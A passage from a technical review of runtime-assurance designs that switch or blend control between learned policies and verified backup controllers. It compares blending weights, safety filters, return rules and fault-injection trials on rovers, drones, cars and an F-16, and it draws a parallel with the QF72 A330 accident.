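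The blend drove better, but it could not have protected the car from a badly faulty network. With a backup weight of w = 0.20, a network steering 30° left and a backup steering 30° right produce a command of 18° left. The weight also changes by only one step per cycle, so moving from 0.05 to full backup control would take 19 cycles, or about 2.5 s, during which the car travels a metre. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where breaking a limit is tolerable.

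### Letting the safety margin set the weight

Later designs tie the weight to the recoverable region. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state and take the smallest margin to any limit along the way. The manoeuvre must also end in a state where the backup can stay safe indefinitely. If h is the resulting margin, the backup's weight is

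w = e^(−βh)

with w = 1 if h is negative. At the edge of the recoverable region, h is zero and the backup has full control, so the machine cannot cross the edge whatever the policy commands. The proof assumes that the weight updates continuously, so a digital controller needs some extra margin.

The formula contains no return rule, but the designer has to choose β. The table shows the backup's weight for three values, with h in metres.

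| Margin h | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 m | 82% | 61% | 14% |
| 0.2 m | 67% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.4 m | 45% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 m | 20% | 2% | under 0.1% |

With β = 2, the policy still shares control 0.8 m from the limit, while with β = 20 the blend behaves almost like a switch. The weight doesn't depend on the policy's command, so the formula as it stands dilutes a command to steer away from the limit as much as one to steer towards it.

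Singletary and colleagues flew the system on a modified F-16 in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of the learned policy and a level 180° turn as the backup manoeuvre. Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the system kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. A simple cap on the command limited g-force, and the measured force overshot the limit by fractions of a g. The flights are strong evidence that a blend can work on a fast, full-size aircraft, but weaker evidence about learned policies, because a pilot can feel the system intervene and adapt, while a network with fixed weights may keep issuing commands that would break the limits.

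### Safe commands with an unsafe average

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that the weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe. Suppose a rover has an obstacle 2 m straight ahead and must keep its centre at least 0.5 m from the obstacle's centre. The policy steers 20° left and the backup 20° right. Either course passes 0.68 m from the obstacle's centre, but an equal mix drives straight into it. The rover needs a heading of at least 14.5° to either side, so giving the backup a weight between about 14% and 86% leads to a collision. Shifting the weight gradually from one controller to the other passes through that range, which a hard switch skips.

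Tying the weight to the margin prevents the collision, because the backup's share reaches 100% while its manoeuvre still works. The rover may still drive toward the obstacle for a while before it swerves.

A collision guard, which ignores unsafe commands, has a different drawback. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) considers cars that blend a driver's commands with those of an automated system. If an inattentive driver looks up, panics and jerks the wheel, the guard keeps the car on a safe path where blending alone would not. But when the guarded car has to merge into heavy traffic, the automation finds no route that meets its safety standard, so it overrides the driver every time and the car stays where it is.

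### Why a blend can oscillate

Jäger and colleagues rejected blending for their delivery robot because it is hard to certify. Neither controller issued the mixed command, so opposing commands can cancel and leave the machine at rest somewhere nobody intended. To make the proof work, the designer may also have to bring in the backup earlier than would otherwise be necessary.

van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, show a related fault in simulation. A point moves along a line towards a wall, with acceleration limited to between −1 and +1. The policy always accelerates at +1 and the backup always brakes at −1. Under the exponential weight, the point never crosses the wall but swings back and forth beside it.

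The swinging follows from the formula. The two commands cancel when the backup's weight is one half. Closer to the wall, the backup has more weight and pushes the point away, and further out the policy pushes it back. At low speed the margin depends almost entirely on position, so the blended command acts like a spring with hardly any damping. In a second simulation, an aircraft flew at 200 m/s beside a boundary it must not cross. The weight flipped between 0 and 1, and the aircraft rolled from side to side.

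They solve this by calculating the smallest weight that satisfies the safety constraint at each moment. The constraint limits how fast the margin may shrink and is written as a + bw ≥ 0, where w is the backup's weight. Here a is negative if the policy's command alone would break the constraint, and b is the improvement from giving the backup full weight. If a is −0.2 and b is 0.8, the smallest sufficient weight is 25%. If a is zero or more, the weight is 0 and the policy has full control. The software repeats this for points along the backup's manoeuvre and uses the largest result. Because the constraint covers speed as well as position, it supplies the missing damping, and the oscillations disappeared in both simulations. This method needs more computation than a simple blend, with 24 equations to simulate for the aircraft instead of 8.

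### Changing the command as little as possible

Choosing the smallest weight is already close to a safety filter. A typical filter looks for the command u nearest to the policy's command that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The constraint lets the margin shrink, but more slowly as less of it remains. Once the policy's command satisfies the constraint, it is the nearest allowed command, so control returns to the policy without a decision.

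For the rover from the first section, h is its distance from an obstacle minus the required 0.21 m. With γ = 2 per second, the rover may approach at no more than 0.4 m/s when h is 0.2 m. The filter then cuts a policy command of 0.8 m/s to 0.4 m/s and leaves a command of 0.3 m/s unchanged. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, corrections begin when h is 0.4 m.

A larger γ would let the policy drive freely for longer, but following the constraint from top speed requires braking at 0.8γ m/s². The rover can brake at only 1.6 m/s², so a γ above 2 could require harder braking than it can manage. With γ = 2, the filter's smooth correction starts 0.61 m from the obstacle at top speed, 0.2 m earlier than the forward switch, which acts at 0.41 m.

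Filters that use learned safety estimates have a similar setting. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes two filters for a robot hand. One switches abruptly to a fallback command when a violation is imminent. The other changes the policy's command as little as needed, and a parameter between 0 and 1 sets how aggressively it overrides the policy near the boundary. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the same kind of parameter.

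A filter can also leave a machine stuck. If the rover's policy keeps driving at an obstacle, the filter slows the rover to a stop in front of the obstacle, and the rover stays there. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) found such resting points at the edge of the safe set, including one that attracted nearby trajectories. Retraining the policy with the filter in place removed these points in the examples tested. This resembles retraining in shadow mode, except that the policy learns from what the machine does under the filter's corrections.

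### Chattering in filters

In the rover example, the correction is zero at the threshold and grows smoothly beyond it, so crossing the threshold barely changes the command. Chattering appears when the correction starts abruptly or when noise moves the machine back and forth across the threshold. Jäger and colleagues say they avoid filters because small changes of state can turn a constraint on and off repeatedly and wear out the motors.

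Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, measured chattering on a small drone. A standard filter of this type checks that a safe path exists but minimises only the next correction. It can therefore let the drone come very close to a boundary and then correct sharply, only for the policy to steer back towards the boundary. With the standard filter, the drone swung by 16.3 cm on average. Minimising the corrections over the next ten steps together reduced the swing to 3.6 cm. The researchers also warn that chattering can itself cause the system to break a limit, because a model fitted to ordinary motion may not accurately predict the response to rapid changes of command.

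Looking ten steps ahead requires simulating the policy, as do the prediction rules for returning control. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reject the simpler option of penalising every rapid change because it would also alter commands that are already safe.

More recent work tries to smooth the filter itself. In tests with noisy measurements, *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) found that smoothing the measurements before they reached the filter removed all chattering but made every run unsafe, with the machine passing the limit by 176 m on average. The policy's command no longer appeared in the safety constraint, so the filter could not influence the machine. The paper's own method builds the smoothing into the constraint. This gave smooth control, although a poorly chosen setting caused enough delay for 8% of runs to cross the limit.

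A further cause of jumps is that many filters define the margin as the smallest of several values, and the correction can change suddenly when a different value becomes the smallest. Alan and De Schutter (2025), in *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions*, replace the minimum with a smooth approximation:

−(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κhₙ))

This smooth minimum is always below the true minimum, by at most ln(n)/κ. With six values and κ = 10, the filter loses at most 0.18 units of margin. A smaller κ makes the filter smoother but more cautious, and Alan and De Schutter calculate how large κ must be to guarantee that the constraint has a solution when the safe set is bounded. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) instead mixes the policy's command with the safe one inside the filter, using a smooth gate.

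### Committing to a stored backup manoeuvre

A filter can also keep a complete backup manoeuvre ready and ask how long the policy may drive before the machine has to start it. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three such methods:

- A backup control barrier function corrects the policy's command so that the manoeuvre always remains available.
- Model predictive shielding applies the single-threshold rule: the policy acts only if one step of it followed by the manoeuvre would be safe.
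- Gatekeeper tries many lengths of policy control, up to a fixed horizon, and chooses the longest that the manoeuvre can still follow safely.

In one simulated task, a robot had to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup manoeuvre was to hide in a side pocket. In the other task, a car drove along a clear lane with a vehicle in the next lane, and its backup manoeuvre was to move to an empty lane beyond that vehicle. The figures are averages over five trials.

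| Method | Hallway: policy's command unchanged | Hallway: reached the goal | Highway: policy's command unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

The first two methods sent the robot back to the pocket each time the obstacle approached. This slow form of chattering kept the robot safe but prevented it from finishing. Gatekeeper let the robot hide once and then leave, because it could check that a safe retreat would be available later, even if not after a single step. On the highway, the first two methods changed lanes unnecessarily.

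This advantage depends on long predictions. In the hallway, gatekeeper simulated up to 10 s of the policy and 12 s of the backup, which requires good models of the policy and the obstacle's motion. With a short horizon, gatekeeper behaves much like model predictive shielding. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) adds bounds on how much worse the resulting path can be than the best one.

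Gatekeeper also still hands over control completely. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, the policy regains control whenever any positive length of policy control passes the test, even a single step of 0.1 s. To prevent such short returns, a designer would have to require that several seconds of policy control pass the test, which is a prediction-based return rule.

### When a return rule is still necessary

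A machine does not need a rule for returning control to the policy if it can safely use the commands between the policy's and the backup's, and if the correction starts from zero. A rover slowing in front of a wall meets both conditions. A fallen humanoid does not, because mixing half of a get-up movement with half of a walking step is unlikely to achieve either. The backup therefore has to take over fully, and the humanoid needs a rule for when to return control to the policy.

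Where blending or filtering works, the designer still has to decide how close to the limit the policy may act freely, by choosing β, γ, κ or the length of the prediction. The compromise is the same as in choosing the width of a hysteresis band, but mistakes are often less serious. A γ that is somewhat too small makes the rover slow down early, whereas a return threshold that is too loose can cause another complete takeover.

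Neither approach tests whether the policy is sound, so signs of tampering still call for a lock-out.

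## Whether a poor return rule can cause an accident

Where blending and filtering don't work, control has to go back to the policy at a definite moment, and researchers disagree about how much harm a badly chosen moment can do. Phan and colleagues write that the choice of return rule "does not affect safety", and Damare and colleagues say the same of their microgrid controller. They reason that if the policy acts unsafely again, the forward switch will hand control back to the backup, so a poor return rule only reduces performance. But designers who impose a compulsory wait or a lock-out assume that returning control too easily can be dangerous.

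### When the forward switch is enough

A poor return rule cannot take the machine out of the recoverable region if the switch logic checks every command the policy sends. Suppose the machine is in that region. If the policy acts, its command has passed the forward check, so the next state is also in the region. If the backup acts, the next state is in the region because the backup never leaves it. The machine therefore stays recoverable whichever controller acts at each step, even if the return rule chooses at random.

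The switch logic that Phan and colleagues published does not check every command. At each step it does one of three things:

- If the policy was in control and its next command fails the forward check, the backup takes over.
- If the backup was in control and the return rule holds, the policy takes over.
- Otherwise nothing changes.

The forward check appears only in the first case, so on the step when control returns, the policy's command goes to the motors unchecked. Phan and colleagues therefore require that the return rule never hold in a state where any command would trigger the forward switch. Their claim applies only to rules that meet this requirement.

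The rover from the first section shows what can happen under two rules that don't meet it. The backup takes over at the last moment, at 0.8 m/s and 0.41 m from an obstacle straight ahead, and whenever the policy has control it accelerates towards the obstacle. One rule returns control as soon as the state is recoverable, and the other returns it after 0.1 s of braking, whatever the state. The table shows which controller drove during each step and how far the rover was from the obstacle afterwards.

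| Time since takeover | Return if recoverable | Return after 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Backup, 0.338 m | Backup, 0.338 m |
| 0.2 s | Policy, 0.266 m | Policy, 0.266 m |
| 0.3 s | Backup, 0.194 m | Backup, 0.194 m |
| 0.4 s | Backup, 0.138 m | Policy, 0.122 m |
| 0.5 s | Backup, 0.098 m | Backup, 0.050 m |
| 0.6 s | Backup, 0.074 m | Policy, collision |
| 0.7 s | Backup, stopped at 0.066 m | |

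Under the first rule, one unchecked command uses up 0.144 m of the designers' 0.21 m margin, and only the remaining 0.066 m prevents a crash. Under the second rule, the rover hits the obstacle, although the forward check fired every time it ran and the backup braked at full power whenever it had control. Checking the first command after each return would prevent both the lost margin and the collision. The rover would still chatter, but it would stop 0.21 m from the obstacle.

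### Which designs protect the first command

Phan and colleagues' distance rule for the rover easily meets their requirement. Their simulation rule meets a weaker version, because it tests only the command the policy is expected to send, and nothing checks that the real network sends that command.

The return rule of Desai and colleagues ensures that the policy's first command after a return is safe, because no command can take the machine from the return set out of the safe set within two periods. The 2025 path-tracking design by Jäger and colleagues applies the same check to takeovers and returns. The policy may act only if its predicted next state is in the recoverable region, and after a takeover the waiting period must also be over.

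Their 2026 design dropped this protection, as an earlier section described, and relies on the certified ellipse being far enough inside the larger region.

Damare and colleagues' design is the hardest to defend in theory. Their theorem states that any Simplex system with a valid forward check stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state, but their switch logic doesn't run that check when control returns, and their return rule makes it only "likely" that the check would pass. When they made the controller raise the voltage continuously, the forward switch fired after 127.4 steps on average, and without it the voltage would have passed its limit after 130.2. In practice, that margin of about three steps was probably enough to absorb one unchecked bad command, though they did not design it for that purpose.

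A forward limit can also include this slack deliberately. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, developed a logic for proving that Simplex designs for cars are safe. Their backup takes over when a safe-distance condition is about to fail, and the policy regains control once the condition is "robustly satisfied". For a car following another, the required distance is

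v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is its comfortable braking rate, B is the front car's hardest braking, and ρ is a response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can for ρ seconds before it brakes. With both cars at 20 m/s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the distance is 25 m without a response time and 40.4 m with a response time of half a second. If control returns at 40.4 m or more, one unchecked command can't cause a collision, provided the control step is shorter than half a second.

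### Does fast switching add a danger of its own?

The main theoretical argument for waiting is that switching quickly between two controllers can cause instability, even if each controller is stable on its own. The minimum wait of Nakamura and colleagues prevents this. Jäger and colleagues relied on this argument in 2025, describing stability as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

This does not contradict Phan and colleagues, because the theorem concerns systems in which nothing blocks a bad command. With a working check on every policy command, alternation can't push the machine out of the recoverable region. *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems* (2022) gives a related result for linear machines with random noise. It proves that the state stays bounded for any switching threshold and any waiting time, so engineers can try different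 values without destabilising the machine. The waiting time still affects how much the switching reduces performance. "Bounded" here means that the average of the fourth power of the state's size stays finite, which does not guarantee that a robot stays within 1 m of its path.

The case for waiting is stronger when the handover itself changes the quantity that the safety limit applies to. Mao and colleagues describe such a case in self-driving vehicles, where the safety envelope limits the error between the vehicle's state and a reference that includes a target speed. Switching to a new target speed changes this error at once, before the vehicle's motion changes. Suppose the envelope allows an error of 4 m/s and the target changes by 3 m/s. If the error was already 2 m/s in the same direction, it becomes 5 m/s, which is outside the envelope. If the system first waits until the error has fallen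 to 0.5 m/s, the switch raises it to 3.5 m/s, which is within the envelope. Mao and colleagues conclude that this effect calls for longer dwell times.

A forward check of only the policy's next command could miss a jump like this. The rover doesn't have this problem because its limit depends on its speed and its distance from obstacles, neither of which changes at the instant of a handover.

Alternation could also excite behaviour that the model leaves out. The model behind Jäger and colleagues' certified region, for example, ignores wheel slip and motor delays. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens, since a proof based on the model can't account for what the model omits.

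### Every return may lead to another rescue

A locked-out policy needs rescuing at most once per mission, whereas a policy that keeps regaining control may need rescuing many times, and the forward switch has to work every time. This argument for a lock-out doesn't depend on stability theory. If one rescue in 100 fails and failures are independent, the chance of a failed rescue is 1% in a mission with one takeover and about 25% in a mission with 28.

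The return rule mostly affects the number of rescues. It has little effect on how difficult each one is, because the forward switch fires at the same boundary however far from it the policy regained control. A wider hysteresis band may delay or prevent the next takeover, but it does not give the backup more time when that takeover happens.

Desai and colleagues simulated their city-patrolling drone flying to randomly chosen points for 104 hours, covering about 1,505 km. They counted 109 cases where a backup took control and avoided a potential failure, and 34 crashes, roughly one for every three hours of flight. In every crash the switch logic had chosen the backup, but the software did not run it in time for the drone to recover.

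The paper doesn't make clear whether the 34 crashes are among the 109 takeovers. If they are separate, the backup came too late in 34 of 143 switches, or 24%. If they are included, it came too late in 34 of 109, or 31%. Either figure is far too high for a real drone. The crashes don't refute SOTER's safety proof, which assumes that the backup runs on schedule, but they show how much a system that returns control depends on that assumption.

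Desai and colleagues blame such crashes on the ordinary operating system they used and believe a real-time system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent them. In the design by Nesti and colleagues, the isolated monitor and backup can have their own real-time operating system, and the backup takes over if the network misses a deadline.

A lock-out would have reduced the number of later takeovers in the drone simulation without making the first one more reliable. With a failure rate of 24% or more, fixing the timing matters far more than choosing a return rule.

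### Fault trials on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues' hardware trials, published in October 2026, are the best physical evidence on whether rescues work. Their delivery robot drove on circular paths of three curvatures with three choices of backup (a slower one, a faster one, or both). They injected 5 to 10 faults into the guarded controller in each of the nine combinations, and repeated the whole set with forward checks that looked 1, 5, 10 and 15 steps ahead. A violation means the robot strayed beyond its 1 m limit. The table totals the nine combinations for each look-ahead.

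| Steps ahead | Takeovers | Violations | Violations per 100 takeovers | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 27 | 56 | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 58 | 36 | 62 | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 129 | 3 | 2 | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The return rule was the same throughout, so the differences come from the forward check. With short look-aheads, more than half of the takeovers ended in a violation. This partly supports Phan and colleagues, because the robot's safety depended mainly on the forward switch. It also means that their guarantee is limited by the quality of the model the switch uses.

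The ten-step trials show why extra handovers matter, with up to 28 takeovers in a series of at most 10 faults. All three violations occurred in the series that used both backups, which had 43 takeovers in total. The series with a single backup had 86 takeovers in total and no violations.

Jäger and colleagues trace the violations to moments when control went directly to the faster backup, which can recover the robot from fewer states than the slower one. The fault was therefore in the choice of backup, not the return rule. But each unnecessary takeover was another chance for that fault to cause a violation. In one of the series with both backups, 27 takeovers led to two violations. If the unnecessary takeovers were as risky as the rest, ten takeovers would have led to fewer than one violation on average.

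None of the 70 rescues at 15 steps led to a violation. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because even with a 4% failure rate, that would happen about one time in 17. The largest deviation, 0.68 m, is more persuasive because it left the robot almost a third of its margin.

The ellipse rule kept the policy from taking control while the robot was far from its path. In one five-step series, the robot strayed 1.72 m and the backup controller's only takeover lasted 62.6 s. A rule that returned control to the policy after a fixed few seconds would have done so when the robot was already in trouble.

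### A close parallel from a passenger aircraft

Neither side of this debate cites a real accident or near miss in which returning control to a learned policy played a part. Their evidence comes mostly from simulations and small robots, so it is a poor guide to whether one has happened elsewhere. The closest documented accident involved a similar flaw, but with a sensor instead of a controller.

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 ft off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending intermittent false values. *In-flight upset*, the report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how, two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false readings of the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) by pitching the aircraft down. The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the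 12 crew, including 12 people seriously.

The computers normally compared the readings from all three units. According to FlightGlobal, when one reading differed significantly, the computers held the last valid value for 1.2 s. If another false value arrived just after the 1.2 s ended, they treated it as valid. The computers accepted the data again because a set time had passed, and they did not check the first value after the wait, much as Phan and colleagues' switch logic does not check the policy's first command.

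Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that the accident was the only known case of this design limitation causing a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The manufacturer then redesigned the algorithm. A 104-hour simulation or a robot trial with 70 takeovers could easily miss a fault that needs such a precise coincidence in timing. Engineers are more likely to find it by checking every path through the switch logic, including the step at which trust returns.

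### The experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would vary only the return rule, keep the machine, policy, backup, forward check and faults the same, and count the violations under each rule.

The nearest existing test is a simulation by Jäger and colleagues that included wheel slip and sensor noise. They varied α, the fraction of the ellipse within which the policy regains control, and ran 10 simulations for each setting. With the faster backup and a ten-step forward check, the robot's largest deviation was 0.77 m for α = 0.8, 0.67 m for 0.9 and 0.81 m for 1.0. With a one-step check it was between 2.4 m and 3.3 m, again with no consistent trend across α. Changing the forward check affected the deviation much more than changing α. But all three values of α were sensible and moved the boundary very little, so the test did not include a poor return rule. The published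 results also give deviations instead of counts of takeovers and violations.

A better comparison would test a lock-out, a fixed wait, the ellipse, a simulation of the policy and the single-threshold rule. Each rule that allows an unchecked first command should also be tested with the check added, to show how much of any danger comes from that command. Faults should occur at the same times under every rule. If the experimenters injected faults only while the policy was in control, a rule that kept the backup in control for longer would face the same number of faults over a longer mission, making its violation rate misleadingly low.

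The results should include violations per takeover as well as violations per mission. If a quick return rule causes more violations per mission but the same number per takeover, the extra violations come from more frequent takeovers, and making each takeover more reliable would reduce them. If violations per takeover also rise, the rule is returning control in states from which recovery is harder. If neither rate changes, Phan and colleagues' claim holds in practice for that machine.

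The experiment is feasible on hardware. If 2% of rescues fail and two rules lead to 10 and 28 takeovers per series, the expected numbers of violations are 0.2 and 0.56 per series. Engineers would need about 46 series under each rule for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. Jäger and colleagues ran 36 series in their circular trials, so comparing two rules would take about two and a half times as much driving.

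## Quick return against repeated handovers: what has been measured

A return rule also determines how much of the policy's speed the machine keeps. If the policy travels at speed vₚ and the backup at a lower speed v_b, each second under the backup puts the machine 1 − v_b/vₚ seconds behind where the policy would have been. Returning control sooner saves some of this time but can soon trigger another takeover. Researchers have measured both effects, though rarely in the same runs.

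### A drone that kept most of its speed

Desai and colleagues timed their drone on a course through four points. On average it took 10 s under the fast controller alone, which risked collisions, 24 s under the backup alone, and 14 s when SOTER switched between them. Switching therefore avoided 10 of the 14 s that the backup alone added. The fast controller came from the drone's standard autopilot software, so the flights measured the time added by switching but did not test a learned policy.

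If both controllers kept their usual pace, the backup was in control for about half the flight. The fast controller would have covered about 71% of the course in 7.1 s, and the backup would have covered the rest in 6.9 s. SOTER's return set was already as large as its proof allows, so a rule with the same guarantee could not have returned control much earlier. Most of the extra 4 s must therefore have come from the forward switch and the slow backup.

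In the 104-hour simulation of flights to random points, the fast controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time. The performance lost with the same design therefore depended heavily on how often the task took the drone close to its limits.

The 109 takeovers in that simulation include only cases where a backup avoided a potential failure, so there may have been other takeovers. If the backups had been in charge for nearly 4% of the time, those 109 would have lasted more than two minutes each on average, far longer than it takes to avoid a building. Landings could explain the long average, because the battery module returns control only above 85% charge. The paper doesn't break the figures down by module.

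### A delivery robot that kept almost none

In 2025, Jäger and colleagues ran each controller 30 times on each of two simulated tracks. On the 70 m square track, the policy averaged 0.730 m/s, the backup 0.490 m/s and the switched system 0.492 m/s. At those speeds, 70 m takes about 96 s, 143 s and 142 s. The switched system was about half a second faster than the backup, while the policy was about 47 s faster.

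By a rough calculation, the 12.45 s wait alone, without the small recoverable region, could account for at most 33 s of the 46 s the robot lost, assuming one takeover at every corner. The robot falls about 4.1 s behind during each wait, because the policy would have covered the same distance in 8.4 s. The track has straights of 10 m and 7.5 m, and its total length fits four of each, so the robot met at most eight corners.

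If each controller drove at its average speed throughout, three or four more takeovers would explain the difference. The two causes would then have made each other worse, because the small region triggered extra takeovers and the wait made each one last at least 12.45 s.

The policy that the researchers deliberately trained poorly did trigger takeovers away from corners. On a nearly straight stretch, it weaved across the path until the robot's heading was 30° off, and the backup took over.

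With the same policy, a long wait didn't always cancel the benefit of switching. On the gently curving track, the policy averaged 0.784 m/s alone but strayed almost 2.9 m. Under Simplex it stayed within the 1 m limit and averaged 0.589 m/s, 18% faster than the backup alone. The combined system kept about a third of the policy's speed advantage over the backup, despite the backup's interventions.

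Another result suggests that the backup's speed matters as much as the return rule. The researchers also tested a conventional path-following controller that adjusts its speed to the path. On the square track, it averaged 0.949 m/s and stayed within 0.734 m of the path, so it was faster than the learned policy and needed no intervention. The backup used a simpler method capped at 0.5 m/s. If the backup had been as fast as the policy, waiting to return control would have added no time.

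### Replacing the wait with a state check

Jäger and colleagues' October 2026 design returns control when the robot enters the certified ellipse. In idealised simulations, recovery took about a fifth of the old wait (2.3 to 2.8 s on average). They also chose faster backups, with target speeds of 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, based on the conventional controller that had done well in 2025.

Recovery took longer in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip, a noisy rotation sensor and only one position update per second. On the hardest parts of a winding path, there were 28 takeovers in ten runs. The robot spent an average of 0.9 s under the slower backup and 5.9 s under the faster one, so a recovery that used both took nearly 7 s.

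The imitation-trained network did better in its three runs on a city course. With a forward check that looked 12 steps ahead, the longest takeovers in the individual runs lasted 0.75, 0.85 and 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within about 0.41 m of its path. A compulsory wait of 12.45 s would have made even the 1.05 s takeover about 12 times as long.

The reported figure of about one takeover per run undercounts handovers because it omits takeovers at the start and end of each run, which the researchers attribute to discontinuities. Leaving these out was reasonable for judging the network, but a user would still experience them.

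The 2026 study reports no average speeds and doesn't compare the new return rule with a fixed wait, so it can't show how much speed the rule gained on its own.

### Waiting for thirty safe commands in a row

In 2022, Musau and colleagues tested a return rule on a one-tenth-scale car. The rule requires the policy to propose 30 safe commands in a row (1.5 s), so it combines a wait with a check of those commands. They raced two or three cars at three speeds, with and without obstacles, and ran each of the 12 combinations five times for one minute.

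| Controller that the backup guarded | Runs with a collision, without switching | Runs with a collision, with switching |
|---|---|---|
| Network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Path tracker following the centre line | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower steering towards open space | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The totals are sums of the paper's results for each combination. Switching helped the network and the path tracker a great deal. Musau and colleagues write that collisions also fell for the gap follower, but they rose in the paper's results. With switching, the gap follower had ten collisions, all at 0.5 m/s with two cars on the track, a setting where it had none without switching.

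The paper doesn't explain this result. The backup is a version of the gap follower with a top speed of 0.3 m/s, and the other car drove at 0.5 m/s. A car that is suddenly slower than the traffic around it may be easier to hit, and if so, keeping the backup in control for longer would increase the danger. Waiting is harmless only if the backup is safe among moving vehicles, and nobody had proved that for this backup.

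A rule that requires an unbroken run of safe verdicts is also sensitive to false alarms. If the check wrongly rejected 1% of harmless commands at random, the policy would wait 1.8 s on average for 30 safe verdicts in a row. The average wait would be 3.7 s at 5% false alarms, about 11 s at 10%, and more than three minutes at 20%. Real false alarms tend to cluster, which shortens the average wait, but the effect would still be large. A designer could avoid it by accepting, for example, 28 safe verdicts out of 30.

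Large allowances for errors in the car's model took much of the driving away from the network, but small ones had almost no effect. With the car's exact position, the network was in control 80.1% of the time with either no allowance or a 10% allowance, 76.3% with 15%, and 56.4% with 25%.

In later experiments, the researchers eliminated the remaining collisions by looking further ahead, and they report that the backup then drove much more of the time. They held the car's target speed constant and published no switch counts, so their results show how the network's share of control varied but not how often control switched.

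### How often quick return led to repeated takeovers

The 2026 hardware trials by Jäger and colleagues are the best source on whether quick return leads to repeated handovers. The ellipse rule returned control with no minimum wait, and each of the 36 series had at most 10 injected faults. In 29 series there were ten or fewer takeovers, which is compatible with one per fault. The other seven had more takeovers than faults, so at least 57 of the 305 takeovers (19%) were repeats or false alarms.

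Fifty of those 57 came from the three series on the gentlest curve with a ten-step forward check, which had 25 to 28 takeovers each. The other four series had 11 to 14 each, so repeated takeover was uncommon but severe when it happened.

Even in the worst case, quick return kept the backup in control for about as long as a fixed wait would have. The 28 takeovers lasted 3.1 s on average, or 87 s in total. With a compulsory wait of 12.45 s and exactly one takeover per fault, the same series would have had 5 to 10 takeovers and between 62 s and 125 s of backup control.

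Elsewhere, quick return used much less backup time. In the six series with a single backup and a 15-step check, 46 takeovers took about 165 s in total, compared with 573 s if each had lasted the fixed wait of 12.45 s. In general, quick return uses less backup time as long as the number of takeovers per fault stays below the fixed wait divided by the average recovery time. With recoveries of 3.5 s, that limit is about 3.6 takeovers per fault.

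The driving-simulator study by Luo and colleagues is one of the few to directly measure the trade-off between handovers and travel time. When their planner searched more possible futures, it switched control less often, but trips took longer, by about 16 s for each switch avoided. The longer search also delayed each decision, which may account for part of the extra time.

The rover study by Phan and colleagues is harder to interpret. In the average rescued run, the backup drove for about 156 steps, which is longer than the average full run of 139 steps in a separate test of 1,000 runs without a backup. Over all 10,000 runs, however, the backup drove only about 5% of the time.

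An average of 15.6 s suggests that something kept repeating, because a clean escape should take much less time. The rover needs 0.5 s to stop from top speed and about 1 s to drive the 0.6 m to the return distance, plus time to turn.

Phan and colleagues report total backup time but not the number of handovers. The policy may have regained control and driven back to the same obstacle several times. Or the backup may have restarted its own manoeuvre several times without handing over, since it picks a new random heading and starts again whenever its path takes it too close to an obstacle.

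### What triggered the unnecessary takeovers

Sensor noise is one cause of repeated handovers. The forward check in Jäger and colleagues' 2026 design depends on how sharply the path curves, which the software estimates by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. With five waypoints on either side of the robot, the estimate follows sharp bends closely, but noise triggers false takeovers. Using 30 averages out the noise, but the software can then underestimate a sharp bend and miss a real danger. The researchers used 30 except in the idealised simulations.

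Noise doesn't easily explain the series with 25 to 28 takeovers. A check that looks 15 steps ahead should be at least as sensitive to noise as one that looks 10 steps ahead, but the 15-step check led to far fewer takeovers on the same curve.

Jumps in the planned path also cause false alarms, such as the one that lasted a single control period. Because control returned quickly, the policy lost only 0.05 s of driving, whereas a compulsory backup period would have taken 12.45 s. Designs with frequent false alarms benefit most from returning control quickly.

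A policy can also cause repeated interventions when it operates outside its training conditions. Nesti and colleagues (2025) used a network that normally commands at most 1 m/s to drive a rover down a corridor about 20 m long and 2 m wide. Their monitor defines three zones around the rover by distance to the nearest wall or obstacle. The safe controller caps the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the inner zone it stops the rover, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

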